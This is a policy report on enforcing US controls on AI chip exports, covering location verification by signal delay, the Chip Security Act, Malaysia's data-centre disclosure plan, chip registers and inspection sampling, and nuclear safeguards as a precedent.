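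BIS has little money for checking where exported chips are. Its total budget was $191 million in mid-2025, and its enforcement budget, about $55 million, had been falling in real terms while its duties grew. CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made $140 million in profit from three reported cases. The White House asked Congress to raise the total budget to $313 million for 2026. CNAS expected the increase to pay for itself through fines, since each of several known cases could have brought a penalty of more than $200 million.

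Rewarding whistleblowers may cost less than hiring inspectors, because smuggling schemes involve warehouse workers, brokers and sales staff who know about them. In April 2025 Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, introduced the bipartisan Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report export violations. CNAS recommends modelling such a programme on that of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. The commission has paid them over $2.2 billion since 2011, which implies penalties of $7 billion to $22 billion. CNAS also wants Congress to let private citizens sue violators and keep a share of the money.

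### How signal delay shows where a chip is

A chip can help to prove its own location, because no signal travels faster than light. The method, which researchers call delay-based location verification, works like this:

1. A trusted computer at a known place, a landmark server, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer put inside it, and sends the result back.
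3. The server checks that the signature belongs to that chip and notes how long the reply took.
4. It multiplies half of that time by the speed of the signal, which gives the greatest distance at which the chip can be.

Because the number is random, no one can prepare the answer in advance. Signals in glass fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip delay adds at most 100 km to the possible distance.

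Suppose an exporter declares that a chip is in a data centre in Johor, 40 km by cable from a landmark server in Singapore. The signal needs at least 0.4 milliseconds for the round trip. Network equipment and signing add more, so the reply might take 4 milliseconds, which would show that the chip is within 400 km of Singapore. A reply from Hainan, the nearest large part of China, almost 2,000 km away, would take about 20 milliseconds by fibre. Even a radio link at the full speed of light would need 13 milliseconds.

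| Fastest reply to the Singapore server | Greatest distance by fibre | What it shows about the chip declared in Johor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 100 km | It is in or near Singapore and southern Johor |
| 4 milliseconds | 400 km | It is not in China, but could be in Kuala Lumpur or Sumatra |
| 20 milliseconds | 2,000 km | It could just be in Hainan |
| 30 milliseconds | 3,000 km | It could be in Shenzhen, or in Johor on a slow network |

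A smuggler in Shenzhen can't make a chip look closer to Singapore than it is, as long as the chip itself is answering, because nobody can remove the delay that distance causes. Anyone can add delay, though, so a slow reply proves very little, and the server should repeat the test and keep the fastest result.

Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s, with Google's cloud computers as the landmark servers. They used cooperative hardware, so the demonstrations show that the timing works but not that it would withstand an owner who tries to cheat. Satellite positioning would work less well because its signals are easy to fake and too weak to pass through data centre walls. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimates that changing the chips' built-in software would cost less than $1 million. It also expects a worldwide system to need 100 to 500 new landmark servers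 at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total, though existing cloud servers might replace some of them.

Nvidia introduced its own software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it estimates location from signal delay and data that the servers send. Customers install a free program that sends these data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. In November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. The tool then covered more than 100,000 chips, roughly 1% of the around 10 million that Nvidia had shipped by the end of 2025 by Epoch AI's count, though many of the rest are in the United States and need no such check.

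### What a prompt reply leaves open

A location check cannot identify who is using a chip. A chip in Johor replies just as quickly whether it is working for a Malaysian bank or for ByteDance, so the check does nothing to enforce the rule on rented computing power. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is enough to detect a move to China but not a move to a neighbouring building.

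The proof also depends on the secret key staying inside the chip. An adversary with enough money and skill could make a chip seem to be somewhere it isn't, according to the same account. This is probably beyond a broker selling a few dozen chips, but a state-backed buyer of thousands might think it worth the effort. The location of older chips is easier to fake, because Nvidia's tool supports signed proof of identity only on its two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). For H100s and H200s, the chips that Hsu smuggled, the tool relies on reports from a program running on the customer's own servers.

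A chip that stops replying may be in China, but it may also be broken, switched off or scrapped, so BIS would still have to send someone to look. If nobody follows up on missing replies, a smuggler doesn't need to fake anything. Officials also need a register of which chips should be replying and from where.

The method would still improve on a visit in one respect, because a dummy server has no key and can't sign anything. If the inspectors in the Supermicro case had asked every machine for a signed reply, the alleged trick should have failed at once.

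### The Chip Security Act, from mandate to assessment

Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, sponsored the *Chip Security Act* in the House in May 2025, and Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced it in the Senate. The first version gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every advanced AI chip before export. A July revision, the *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), doubled the time and accepted other kinds of proof. In June 2026, Huizenga proposed a third version, the *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), as an addition to the defence bill.

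| | May 2025 | July 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the requirement | Within 180 days | Within one year | Within one year, after a report to Congress at 210 days |
| What an exported chip needs | Location verification | Location verification, which can include audits or company certificates | Any reliable check on whether it went to a country of concern |
| Reporting diversion to BIS | Licence holders must do it | Licence holders must do it | Commerce may require reports of failed checks |
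| Disabling smuggled chips | Commerce must study ways to alter them | No kill switch required | No kill switch required |
| Record of each chip's place and user | Commerce may keep one | Commerce may keep one | Commerce may keep one |
| Waiver | None | Only after Commerce has tried a rule on foreign chips | For undue burden on US competitiveness, with further conditions |

Under the June text, a "chip security mechanism" can be an audit at the buyer's site, periodic statements by a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for, the signal-delay check, or anything else that gives Commerce "significant confidence". The statements make sense for an American cloud company that runs its own data centres abroad, since it has custody of the chips and a lot to lose by lying. Audits of a foreign buyer are more doubtful, because the Supermicro defendants allegedly staged that kind of check.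 Commerce may set different requirements for different countries and companies, so it could ask for signed replies in Malaysia and accept certificates in Germany, or accept audits everywhere.

Under another provision, the June text does not direct Commerce to apply any of these requirements to chips inside the United States. Hsu bought his chips from Lenovo in a sale that looked domestic, and a smuggler who hides an export will not ask for the chips to be enrolled first. The bill would have caught his shipments only if Nvidia had enabled the check on every chip it sold, wherever the buyer was. The bill would cover the Supermicro servers, which left the country as declared exports.

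### Backdoors and foreign customers

Industry groups opposed the bill from the start. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and others complained to the House Foreign Affairs Committee about "burdensome" tracking, and asked for a full review of technical feasibility before Congress legislated. The June 2026 version grants much of that request by opening with an assessment and a long consultation. Companies also called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but that argument weakened when Nvidia made its own tracking tool compulsory for some customers.

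The security objection is that any feature that reports on a chip or controls it from outside also gives hackers and spies a way in. In 2025 the Chinese authorities questioned Nvidia about the security of its chips, a concern that the bill seems to have encouraged. Nvidia answered that its chips contain no kill switches or backdoors and argued that both would be bad ideas. It has also said, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products." Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* quotes this statement alongside the new requirement. Strictly speaking, the statement and the requirement are compatible, because customers install Fleet Intelligence themselves and know that it is there.

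The objection was stronger against the first version of the bill, which directed Commerce to examine ways of verifying what a chip was computing and of altering illegally acquired chips. That comes close to what Beijing feared. The July 2025 draft dropped both ideas, and the sponsors added that the law would not require a kill switch, geofencing (a feature that stops a chip working outside a set area) or anything that undermined a chip's cybersecurity. A chip's signed reply to a server discloses its identity and rough distance, but nothing about the data it is processing. Some risk remains because more software means more possible flaws, and the June text requires Commerce to study new vulnerabilities before it demands stronger mechanisms.

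Without a kill switch, a chip keeps working for whoever has it, even after location checks show that it has gone missing. The government would have to act against the seller or the intermediary instead, for example by refusing them further chips.

Nvidia worries that foreign buyers will distrust American chips and turn to Huawei, though most could not switch for some years because Huawei makes too few chips. The sponsors argue that the effect could be the opposite, and suggest in their bill that reliable checks would let the United States relax export rules and send partners larger shipments more quickly. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, which has customers in Malaysia, seems to agree in part. He told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that new rules were another hurdle for honest buyers, but that his company would gladly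 adopt Nvidia's tool if it helped them get approval.

In 2025, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer that tracking is useful only if the US government wants to keep chips from China, and that this might not last. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since stopped its H200 sales to China. The approved sales could have supplied more computing power than Epoch AI's median estimate of what smugglers had delivered in two years.

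### The December 2026 defence bill

Attitudes in Washington hardened after the scandal over Huang and the former Megaspeed executive. By mid-November the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, contained the Chip Security Act and two related measures, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. Each would control a different thing:

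- **The Chip Security Act** would make Commerce require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips abroad.
- **The AI Overwatch Act** would stop companies selling chips of Blackwell quality to China for at least 18 months, by one account, while Lau and colleagues describe a permanent ban in the draft that circulated in November. It would also restrict Chinese access to such chips in foreign data centres. That could give the November rule on rented computing power the clear legal basis that lawyers say it lacks.
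- **The MATCH Act** would have the government negotiate with allies over chipmaking machines and then impose controls on their companies directly. An earlier draft banned firms such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but the current one lets them do so with US permission.

On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, chair of the Banking Committee, gave the last approval that leaders needed to include all three measures in the annual defence bill, Eastland reported for Bloomberg. The reward programme for informers was not among them. At the time of that report, Congress had not yet published or passed the final package. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the three measures are now likely to become law, though the White House often seeks changes at this stage. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to have an earlier chip measure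 removed from the annual bill.

President Trump had not publicly endorsed the bills when they gathered momentum in November, although his officials had helped word two of them. If the final text keeps the June timetable and he signs it in December, Commerce will have to report on its chosen mechanisms around July 2027 and issue the rule by December 2027.

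## Registers of AI chips: Malaysia's plan and proposals to record every chip

The Chip Security Act would allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. Malaysia announced in November 2026 that it would start a partial record of its own. Researchers have proposed much fuller registers that would track every advanced chip from manufacture to disposal.

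### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Malaysia had approved 117 data centre projects by November 2026, and 55 of them were running. The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* reports that the projects with a secured electricity supply total 12.3 gigawatts. At about 2,000 watts per chip, including cooling and everything else on the site, that could power about six million AI chips. Much of that power will go to ordinary cloud services, but if even a tenth went to AI chips, a register would have to cover about 600,000 of them.

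The United States had been pressing for closer tracking since early 2025, when it asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, according to Fortune (2025). That July, Malaysia's trade ministry (MITI) introduced a permit requirement for anyone who exports high-performance AI chips of US origin or moves them through the country, according to its statement *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025).

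The law behind the statement is narrower. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), an exporter must give 30 days' notice if it knows or has reason to suspect that the goods will be used for a "restricted activity", which means work on weapons of mass destruction or dealings with people who do such work. On the law firm's reading, a trader who sends Nvidia servers to an ordinary Chinese cloud company may not have to notify anyone. The ministry could still insist on notice in every case, and the penalties run up to ten years in prison for a person who knowingly breaks the rule and RM20 million (about US$4.8 million) for a company. Adding the chips to Malaysia's main control list would remove the doubt. The government said in 2025 that it was considering this, but its notice to the World Trade Organization a year later, WTO's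 *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026), still describes them as unlisted goods.

Officials also can't tell from a permit rule which chips are already in the country. On 12 November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that a new law would make data centres disclose how many graphics processing units (GPUs, the kind of chip Nvidia sells) they import. They would also have to report their electricity use, locations, operators and largest cloud customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*. The government would keep collecting this information after approving a project.

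That day, Johari said some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips legally and then shipped them abroad. Six days later he said he had yet to see documents showing that any tenant had done so, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. If both statements are right, the government knows of the practice but lacks the records to prove a case.

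Johari has since limited the plan to chips under US export controls, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). Operators would not have to declare ordinary hardware. The register's coverage would change whenever Washington changed its rules, and it would exclude Huawei chips. It could help catch smugglers of American chips, but it would not measure Malaysia's total computing power.

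The ministry also had no details of the data centres' customers in China. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, said that operators had never had to provide them and that most are bound by confidentiality agreements. On 1 December Johari told Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." He has asked the United States for a list of buyers, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

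BIS should soon be able to supply much of that list, because the November rule requires licences and monthly sales reports that name the buyer. BIS will know less about chips that arrived earlier or changed hands afterwards, and Malaysia is better placed to find out which building they are in. Johari has offered to tell US officials where particular chips are.

The Digital Ministry expects to bring its data centre bill to Parliament in 2027, if the government approves it. Malaysia therefore probably won't be able to compel disclosure before the US licensing deadline on 17 February.

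The drafters will also have to decide whether to count chips that tenants bring in. The ministry described Speedmatrix, the Megaspeed subsidiary, as a tenant that brought in its own servers and chips, according to *Govt Urges Transparency From NVIDIA Regarding Its Corporate Partners*. A law that made operators count only the chips they import would have missed all of Speedmatrix's. Johari also has not said whether operators must report models and serial numbers, or whether inspectors will visit. Without serial numbers, a tenant could ship out new chips and replace them with old ones without changing the total.

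### Checking the count against the electricity meter

Working chips need power, so if a data centre has imported 10,000 of them and draws almost no electricity, there is reason to ask why. Electricity use gives only a rough count of chips, though, because some models draw more power than others. Nvidia rates the H100 and H200 at 700 watts each and the newer B200 at 1,000 watts, so 7 megawatts could power 10,000 of the older chips alone or 7,000 of the newer ones. Servers and cooling might bring the site's total to about 14 megawatts.

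Knowing the chip model helps, but its power rating is a maximum. Ten thousand H200s running at 90% of their rated power draw 6.3 megawatts, the same as 9,000 running at full power. A smuggler who had shipped out a tenth of the chips could therefore attribute the lower power draw to light use. Chips may also sit in boxes for months before installation, which looks the same on the meter as smuggling.

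Large gaps are harder to explain. The roughly 50,000 chips missing from Nvidia's count at Megaspeed's sites would draw 35 megawatts at 700 watts each, or about 70 megawatts with servers and cooling. If Megaspeed had declared those chips installed and running, the electricity bill should have shown that they were missing.

A smuggler could fake the load with heaters or old servers. Drawing 7 megawatts for a year takes about 61 million kilowatt-hours, which would cost roughly $6 million at an assumed 10 cents each. The 10,000 chips are worth far more, several hundred million dollars.

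Malaysia also plans to charge data centres for all the electricity capacity they reserve, so one that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 50 would pay for 100. The government mainly wants to stop developers hoarding capacity. Tom's Hardware thinks the charge will also discourage companies from pretending to use chips in Malaysia. A smuggler could reserve less capacity to avoid the charge, but the declared chips would then need more power than the contract provides, and officials can check for that without visiting the site.

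### Following a chip through its life

The fuller proposals start with the chip instead of the building. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a way for governments to verify that developers follow agreed rules on training large models. It depends on a directory of who owns each data centre chip. Shavit's scheme and later ones would together record the following events:

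1. **Manufacture.** The maker gives each chip a unique number, preferably burned into the silicon so that inspectors can read it both by eye and through software. Shavit would begin the chain of custody earlier, with the wafers that leave the factory for cutting and packaging. If any go missing on the way, the last holder is responsible.
2. **Sale.** The seller reports the transfer and the buyer confirms it. Without that confirmation, a dishonest seller could name an innocent company as the new owner and send the chip elsewhere.
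3. **Resale.** Each later owner does the same. A chip that goes from Nvidia to a server maker, a distributor, a reseller and finally a data centre produces four entries.
4. **Rental.** The owner stays the same while the user changes. A record of large rentals would let officials add up a customer's contracts with several providers, which nobody can do under the November rule on rented computing power. Rentals by the hour would need automatic reporting or an exemption.
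5. **Repair.** A broken chip goes back and its replacement arrives with a new number.
6. **Destruction or loss.** The owner reports it and closes the entry. If many chips vanish at once, officials investigate.

Owners can blame missing chips on repairs or losses, but failure rates limit how many they can plausibly explain this way. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at a US supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips should report around 45 failures a year, and an owner who reported 500 could expect an inspection.

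### Who would keep the register

Nvidia already has much of the data a register would need, since it numbers its chips and knows who first buys them. But it may never learn of later resales, and if it ran the register, it would be policing its own customers.

Before the 2024 US election, Convergence Analysis, a research group, proposed that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) run a register of chips and their transfers. BIS could start with two or three companies, because Nvidia and AMD had over 95% of the market for high-end AI chips. Most other designers rent out access to their chips instead of selling them. The group warned that BIS would need more money, which Congress would have to approve.

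Avellar and Grunewald also want BIS to keep a register. Its present records come from licence applications and export filings, so they show how many chips a company has received over time but not how many it has now. BIS does get inventory reports twice a year from foreign data centres it has approved in advance under a special programme. Requiring the same reports from other buyers would be a fairly modest first step.

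Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a four-stage plan for the United States and its allies. They would first give every advanced chip a unique identity and register its transfers, then add chain-of-custody rules and random audits. Chips made later would carry security features such as location verification. In the last stage, the allies would refuse to supply chips to countries that stayed outside an international AI agency.

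Belfield suggests that the first stage could work with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Those reports would cover a very large share of the chips but hardly any of the likely smuggling. Hsu bought his chips from Lenovo, the Supermicro charges concern a server maker and its customer, and Megaspeed was a young cloud company. The audits in Belfield's second stage would have to reach companies like these.

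Shavit wants an international group of governments to keep the directory so that rivals can rely on the same data, since China would be unlikely to trust a list kept by Washington. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which aims to make a pause in the largest training runs enforceable, also proposes an international body. Under its plan, customs officers would seize unregistered chips at the border, and independent auditors would visit large data centres.

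Another proposal would have an international non-profit run the register and publish its contents by default. To encourage honest reporting, chip makers would pay a deposit of perhaps 5% of the price ($2,000 on a $40,000 chip), which the registered owner would get back over five years. A deposit of that size might persuade a careless owner to keep the entry up to date, but it would do little to deter a smuggler.

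| Keeper | Who could read the register | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | The company, and officials on request | Already has serial numbers and first buyers | Loses sight of resales; profits from the customers it checks |
| BIS | US officials and perhaps approved auditors | Can refuse further exports | Little money; weak access to foreign records |
| Malaysian government | Undecided | Has legal power over local sites and tenants | Covers one country and only US-controlled chips |
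| United States and allies | Probably the member governments | Covers the main makers | Leaves out China |
| International group of governments | Member governments and their inspectors | Rivals might trust it | Needs an agreement between them |
| Non-profit organisation | Everyone | Outsiders can spot false entries | No power to compel reports without governments' help |

Malaysia has not decided who could read its register. The Straits Times' report on Johari's speech in Parliament refers to a public registry, but Tan recommends confidential reporting so that officials can find the affected sites without exposing commercial information.

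### How many chips to inspect

Officials don't have to check every chip to have a good chance of finding that some are missing. If a share *f* of the registered chips is missing, a random check finds a chip in its place with probability 1 − *f*, so the chance that *n* checks find at least one missing chip is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If 1% of the chips are missing, 300 checks give 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

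| Share of chips missing | Chance of finding a gap with 100 checks | With 300 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 63% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 3% | About 30,000 |

Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 chips, so the missing 50,000 were about 37% of the total. Checking ten of the chips at random would have had about a 99% chance of finding at least one missing.

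The size of the register barely affects these chances, so 300 checks work as well for 10 million chips as for 100,000. But a 1% loss means 1,000 missing chips in a register of 100,000 and 100,000 in a register of 10 million, and 100,000 H100s would be enough for a training run the size of Grok 4's. Officials would need about 30,000 checks to catch a loss of 1,000 chips among 10 million.

Checks would be less reliable in practice than the formula implies. Registers contain mistakes, and if 1% of entries are out of date, 300 checks will find about three gaps even if nobody has smuggled anything, so a single gap can justify questions but not a penalty. The formula also assumes that officials pick chips from the whole register. If they save on travel by visiting only five of Malaysia's 55 working data centres, and one centre has sold all its chips, they have a 9% chance of visiting that centre,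 however many chips they count.

Avellar and Grunewald propose a way to avoid the travel. BIS would pick serial numbers at random, and each owner would have 24 to 48 hours to ship the chip to a US embassy, consulate or trade office. Staff would check it and send it back, and BIS could lend the owner a spare in the meantime. They argue that this would add little to the swaps that data centres already make for repairs. That is true if BIS spreads 300 requests across a country with 500,000 chips, where owners would already replace about 2,250 a year. At a single site with 10,000 chips, 300 requests would be nearly seven times the usual annual number of replacements.

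A smuggler might also be able to fly a chip from Shenzhen to Johor within 48 hours. Avellar and Grunewald suggest requiring an established courier, whose records would make that harder to hide. Embassy staff would also have to recognise replicas and swapped labels, so it would help to power up the chip and request a signed reply from it.

Shavit's inspections are more ambitious, because they are meant to catch a forbidden training run even when every chip is where it should be. At random moments, on average once every ten days, each chip would save a fingerprint of the model it was training. An inspector would confirm the chip's serial number, read the fingerprints and look for tampering.

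A run of about 10²⁵ FLOP that lasts 30 days needs about 3,800 H100s by Shavit's figures, which use the H100's 16-bit speed. If the developer owns 100,000, the run occupies 3.8% of them, and each of those chips has a 95% chance of having saved at least one fingerprint during the month. Inspecting one chip at random therefore catches the run about 3.6% of the time. For a 90% chance of catching it, inspectors must check about 63 chips a month, or some 770 a year.

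Shavit assumed 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, and estimated that 232,000 inspections a year would be needed. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Companies have since shipped about twice as many chips as Shavit assumed, which would double the work. But a training run like Grok 4's is 50 times larger than those in Shavit's estimate, and if the other assumptions hold, fewer than ten inspectors could look for runs of that size. Makers would first have to build the fingerprinting into their chips and owners would have to accept it, which would be harder than finding the inspectors.

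### Old chips, foreign chips and foreign sellers

A register that starts now would miss the roughly 20 million AI chips that companies shipped by the end of 2025, including those already smuggled into China. Officials could fill in part of the record from Nvidia's sales data and require owners to enrol the chips they have before buying more. Old chips also lose importance quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's 2026 chips have, on average, about four times the computing power of an H100. But a large stock of H100s will remain useful for years, and owners who obtained them illegally won't enrol them. Shavit's advice to start early is therefore sensible.

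Chips made outside the register are a smaller problem for export enforcement than for AI safety. A register of American chips is enough for BIS, since nobody needs to smuggle Huawei chips into China, but a register meant to show who can train a dangerous model would have to include Huawei's chips too. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes registering chip factories as well, with random inspections to confirm that they aren't making unregistered AI chips. Chinese factories would be open to these inspections only if Beijing agreed, probably under a treaty. For now the gap is fairly small, because Huawei's output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's.

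Companies could reasonably worry about commercial secrecy, because a full register would reveal how fast each was expanding, where, and for which customers. Governments already keep similar information confidential. American exporters, for example, file shipment details with officials that competitors cannot see. Officials could publish national totals and let each company check its own entries. Shavit would also let owners remove the chips' storage and send them to a neutral site, so that inspectors need not enter the data centre. But if the register is closed, rivals and journalists can't use it to point out that a supposed data centre is an empty warehouse.

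The same data would interest thieves. At $40,000 each, 10,000 chips are worth $400 million. Large data centres are conspicuous and guarded anyway, so the most sensitive entries would probably be for warehouses and shipments in transit. Officials could store addresses separately from serial numbers and delay publishing movements. A register would also make stolen chips harder to sell to honest buyers, who could look up the serial numbers, though it presumably wouldn't deter buyers in China's grey market.

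The legal reach of a US register is the hardest of these problems. Convergence Analysis found American precedents for making US companies report transfers of military goods, but none for making two foreign companies report a sale to each other. The US government could threaten to cut off companies that refused, using its claim to jurisdiction over foreign goods made with American technology. The group expected allies to object to that much surveillance. American export law already applies to goods after they leave the country, as Avellar and Grunewald point out, so BIS can fine a foreign reseller for an illegal sale. To learn about the sale, though, BIS usually needs company records in another country and that country's help.

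Malaysia's plan could supply some of that help. Malaysian companies have to obey Malaysian disclosure law whether or not they accept American jurisdiction, and officials in Kuala Lumpur can enter buildings in Johor. If Indonesia, Thailand and Singapore passed similar laws and shared serial numbers with one another and with BIS, they could follow a chip through several resales without an American law covering the whole chain. Each government would still have to want to know where the chips went. Data centres made up 35% of the investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, and Johari has said that the US restrictions on the Megaspeed group may be temporary.

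## Nuclear supplies: inventories, trigger lists and Iran's procurement channel

Governments have kept inventories of nuclear material and controlled sales of nuclear equipment for about fifty years. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) audits stocks of uranium and plutonium, and a group of exporting countries maintains lists of sensitive goods. From 2016 to 2025, most sales of those goods to Iran also needed UN Security Council approval. Belfield's plan for an "IAEA for AI" takes its name from the nuclear system, and a draft AI treaty also borrows from it.

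### Balancing the books

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, and inspectors check the declarations. Much of this work is like stocktaking. A plant's operator records how much material it had at the start of a period, what arrived, what left and what remains at the end. Inspectors call any shortfall "material unaccounted for".

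To judge a shortfall, they compare it with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough for a bomb. The IAEA sets this at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 (the isotope that sustains a chain reaction) in highly enriched uranium. An imaginary plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel might report these figures for a year:

| Plutonium | kg |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 100 |
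| Plus receipts | 800 |
| Minus shipments | 790 |
| Expected closing stock | 110 |
| Measured closing stock | 106 |
| Unaccounted for | 4 |

The missing 4 kg is half a significant quantity, but it may be only measurement error. Plutonium moves through such a plant as liquid and powder, which can't be measured exactly. If the typical error is 0.3%, that is about 2.4 kg on the receipts, the same on the shipments and 0.3 kg on each stock. Because these errors partly cancel, the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 3.4 kg. A plant from which nothing had been diverted would then show a shortfall of 4 kg or more about one year in eight.

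If inspectors raised the alarm only when more than 5.6 kg seemed to be missing, they would limit false alarms to one year in twenty and catch a theft of 8 kg about three times in four. At a plant ten times the size, the combined error would be 34 kg and the alarm level 56 kg, so they would catch the same theft only 8% of the time. The IAEA therefore also uses seals and cameras, and has large plants take stock more often. Finished fuel is much easier to check, because inspectors can count the assemblies and read their serial numbers.

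Inventories also depend on inspectors' access. The IAEA estimated Iran's stock of enriched uranium at 6,604.4 kg on 26 October 2024, according to the UN Security Council's *Eighteenth six-month report of the Facilitator* (2024). Since February 2021 inspectors had been unable to verify the exact stock on any given day and had relied on Iran's own estimates for a small part of it. Iran had also removed much of the inspectors' monitoring equipment, and they had lost track of how many centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas) it was making.

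Inspectors have not been able to verify Iran's uranium stock since Israel and the United States struck Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The stock included 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, according to Gulf News' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). If all of that was enriched to 60%, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Inspectors would have to measure the stock again before they could resume the accounts.

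### The suppliers' lists and the Khan network

The Nuclear Suppliers Group began after India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The group now has 48 members and keeps two control lists. The trigger list covers items made for nuclear use, such as reactors, fuel and centrifuges. Exporting one requires IAEA inspections in the buyer's country. The dual-use list covers goods that also have ordinary industrial uses, such as carbon fibre and precise machine tools. Members added it in 1992, after inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme.

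The group decides by consensus, so one member can block a change to the lists or a new member. China's objection was enough to stop India joining in 2016. The group's guidelines are not a treaty, and each government grants or refuses its own licences.

Members also tell one another about refusals. Albright and Stricker (2016) explain in *Status of the Iran Nuclear Deal's Procurement Channel*, a critical study they later updated, that a supplier that wants to sell a similar item to the same buyer must first ask the refusing government for its reasons. This stops a buyer from trying one country after another until one agrees. The US rule on rented computing power has no similar provision.

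The Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan showed how a buyer could get round the lists. In the 1970s he worked for a Dutch contractor in Europe's enrichment industry, took centrifuge designs home and built up Pakistan's enrichment programme. His agents bought parts and materials instead of complete machines. A Dutch company sold Pakistan thousands of unfinished steel centrifuge tubes, which the export rules of the time did not clearly cover. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, often through Dubai, and had some parts made in countries outside the suppliers' group.

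In October 2003 a ship bound for Libya was diverted to Italy, where officials found centrifuge parts from a factory in Malaysia. The manufacturer said it had thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004. American and British intelligence were mainly responsible for exposing him. The IAEA's accounts covered only material that countries had declared, and Khan was selling the means to secretly make more.

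The Security Council responded in April 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires every UN member to outlaw help for terrorists and other non-state groups seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control exports of related goods. Until then, many countries outside the suppliers' group had no such controls. The suppliers' group also adopted a "catch-all" rule that year, which requires exporters to get a licence even for unlisted goods if they know the goods are meant for a nuclear weapons programme.

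Resolution 1540 contains no common list of goods and no penalty for weak laws. Malaysia did not pass a comprehensive export control act until 2010. Malaysia now applies the same act to AI chips, which helps explain why its notice requirement for the chips is so narrow.

### How the Iran channel worked

In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The Security Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231, which replaced earlier bans on nuclear supplies with case-by-case approval through a procurement channel that opened in January 2016.

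The channel covered everything on the suppliers' two lists, including dual-use goods for a car factory. Exporting governments also had to submit any unlisted item they thought could help Iran break the deal. *Annex IV*, the part of the agreement that covers the channel, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), extends the requirement to related services, finance and Iranian investments in uranium mining abroad. Governments only had to give notice of some supplies, including equipment for light-water reactors (the common kind of power reactor) and for agreed changes to two sensitive sites, Fordow and Arak.

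A sale went through these steps:

1. The exporter applied to its own government, which sent a proposal to the Security Council. The proposal had to include a certificate of end use from Iran. Iran's atomic energy organisation signed for nuclear goods and its industry ministry for everything else.
2. A working group considered it. China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain, the United States and Iran each had a seat, and an EU official coordinated without a vote. Members had 20 working days, or 30 if one of them asked for more time. Silence counted as consent.
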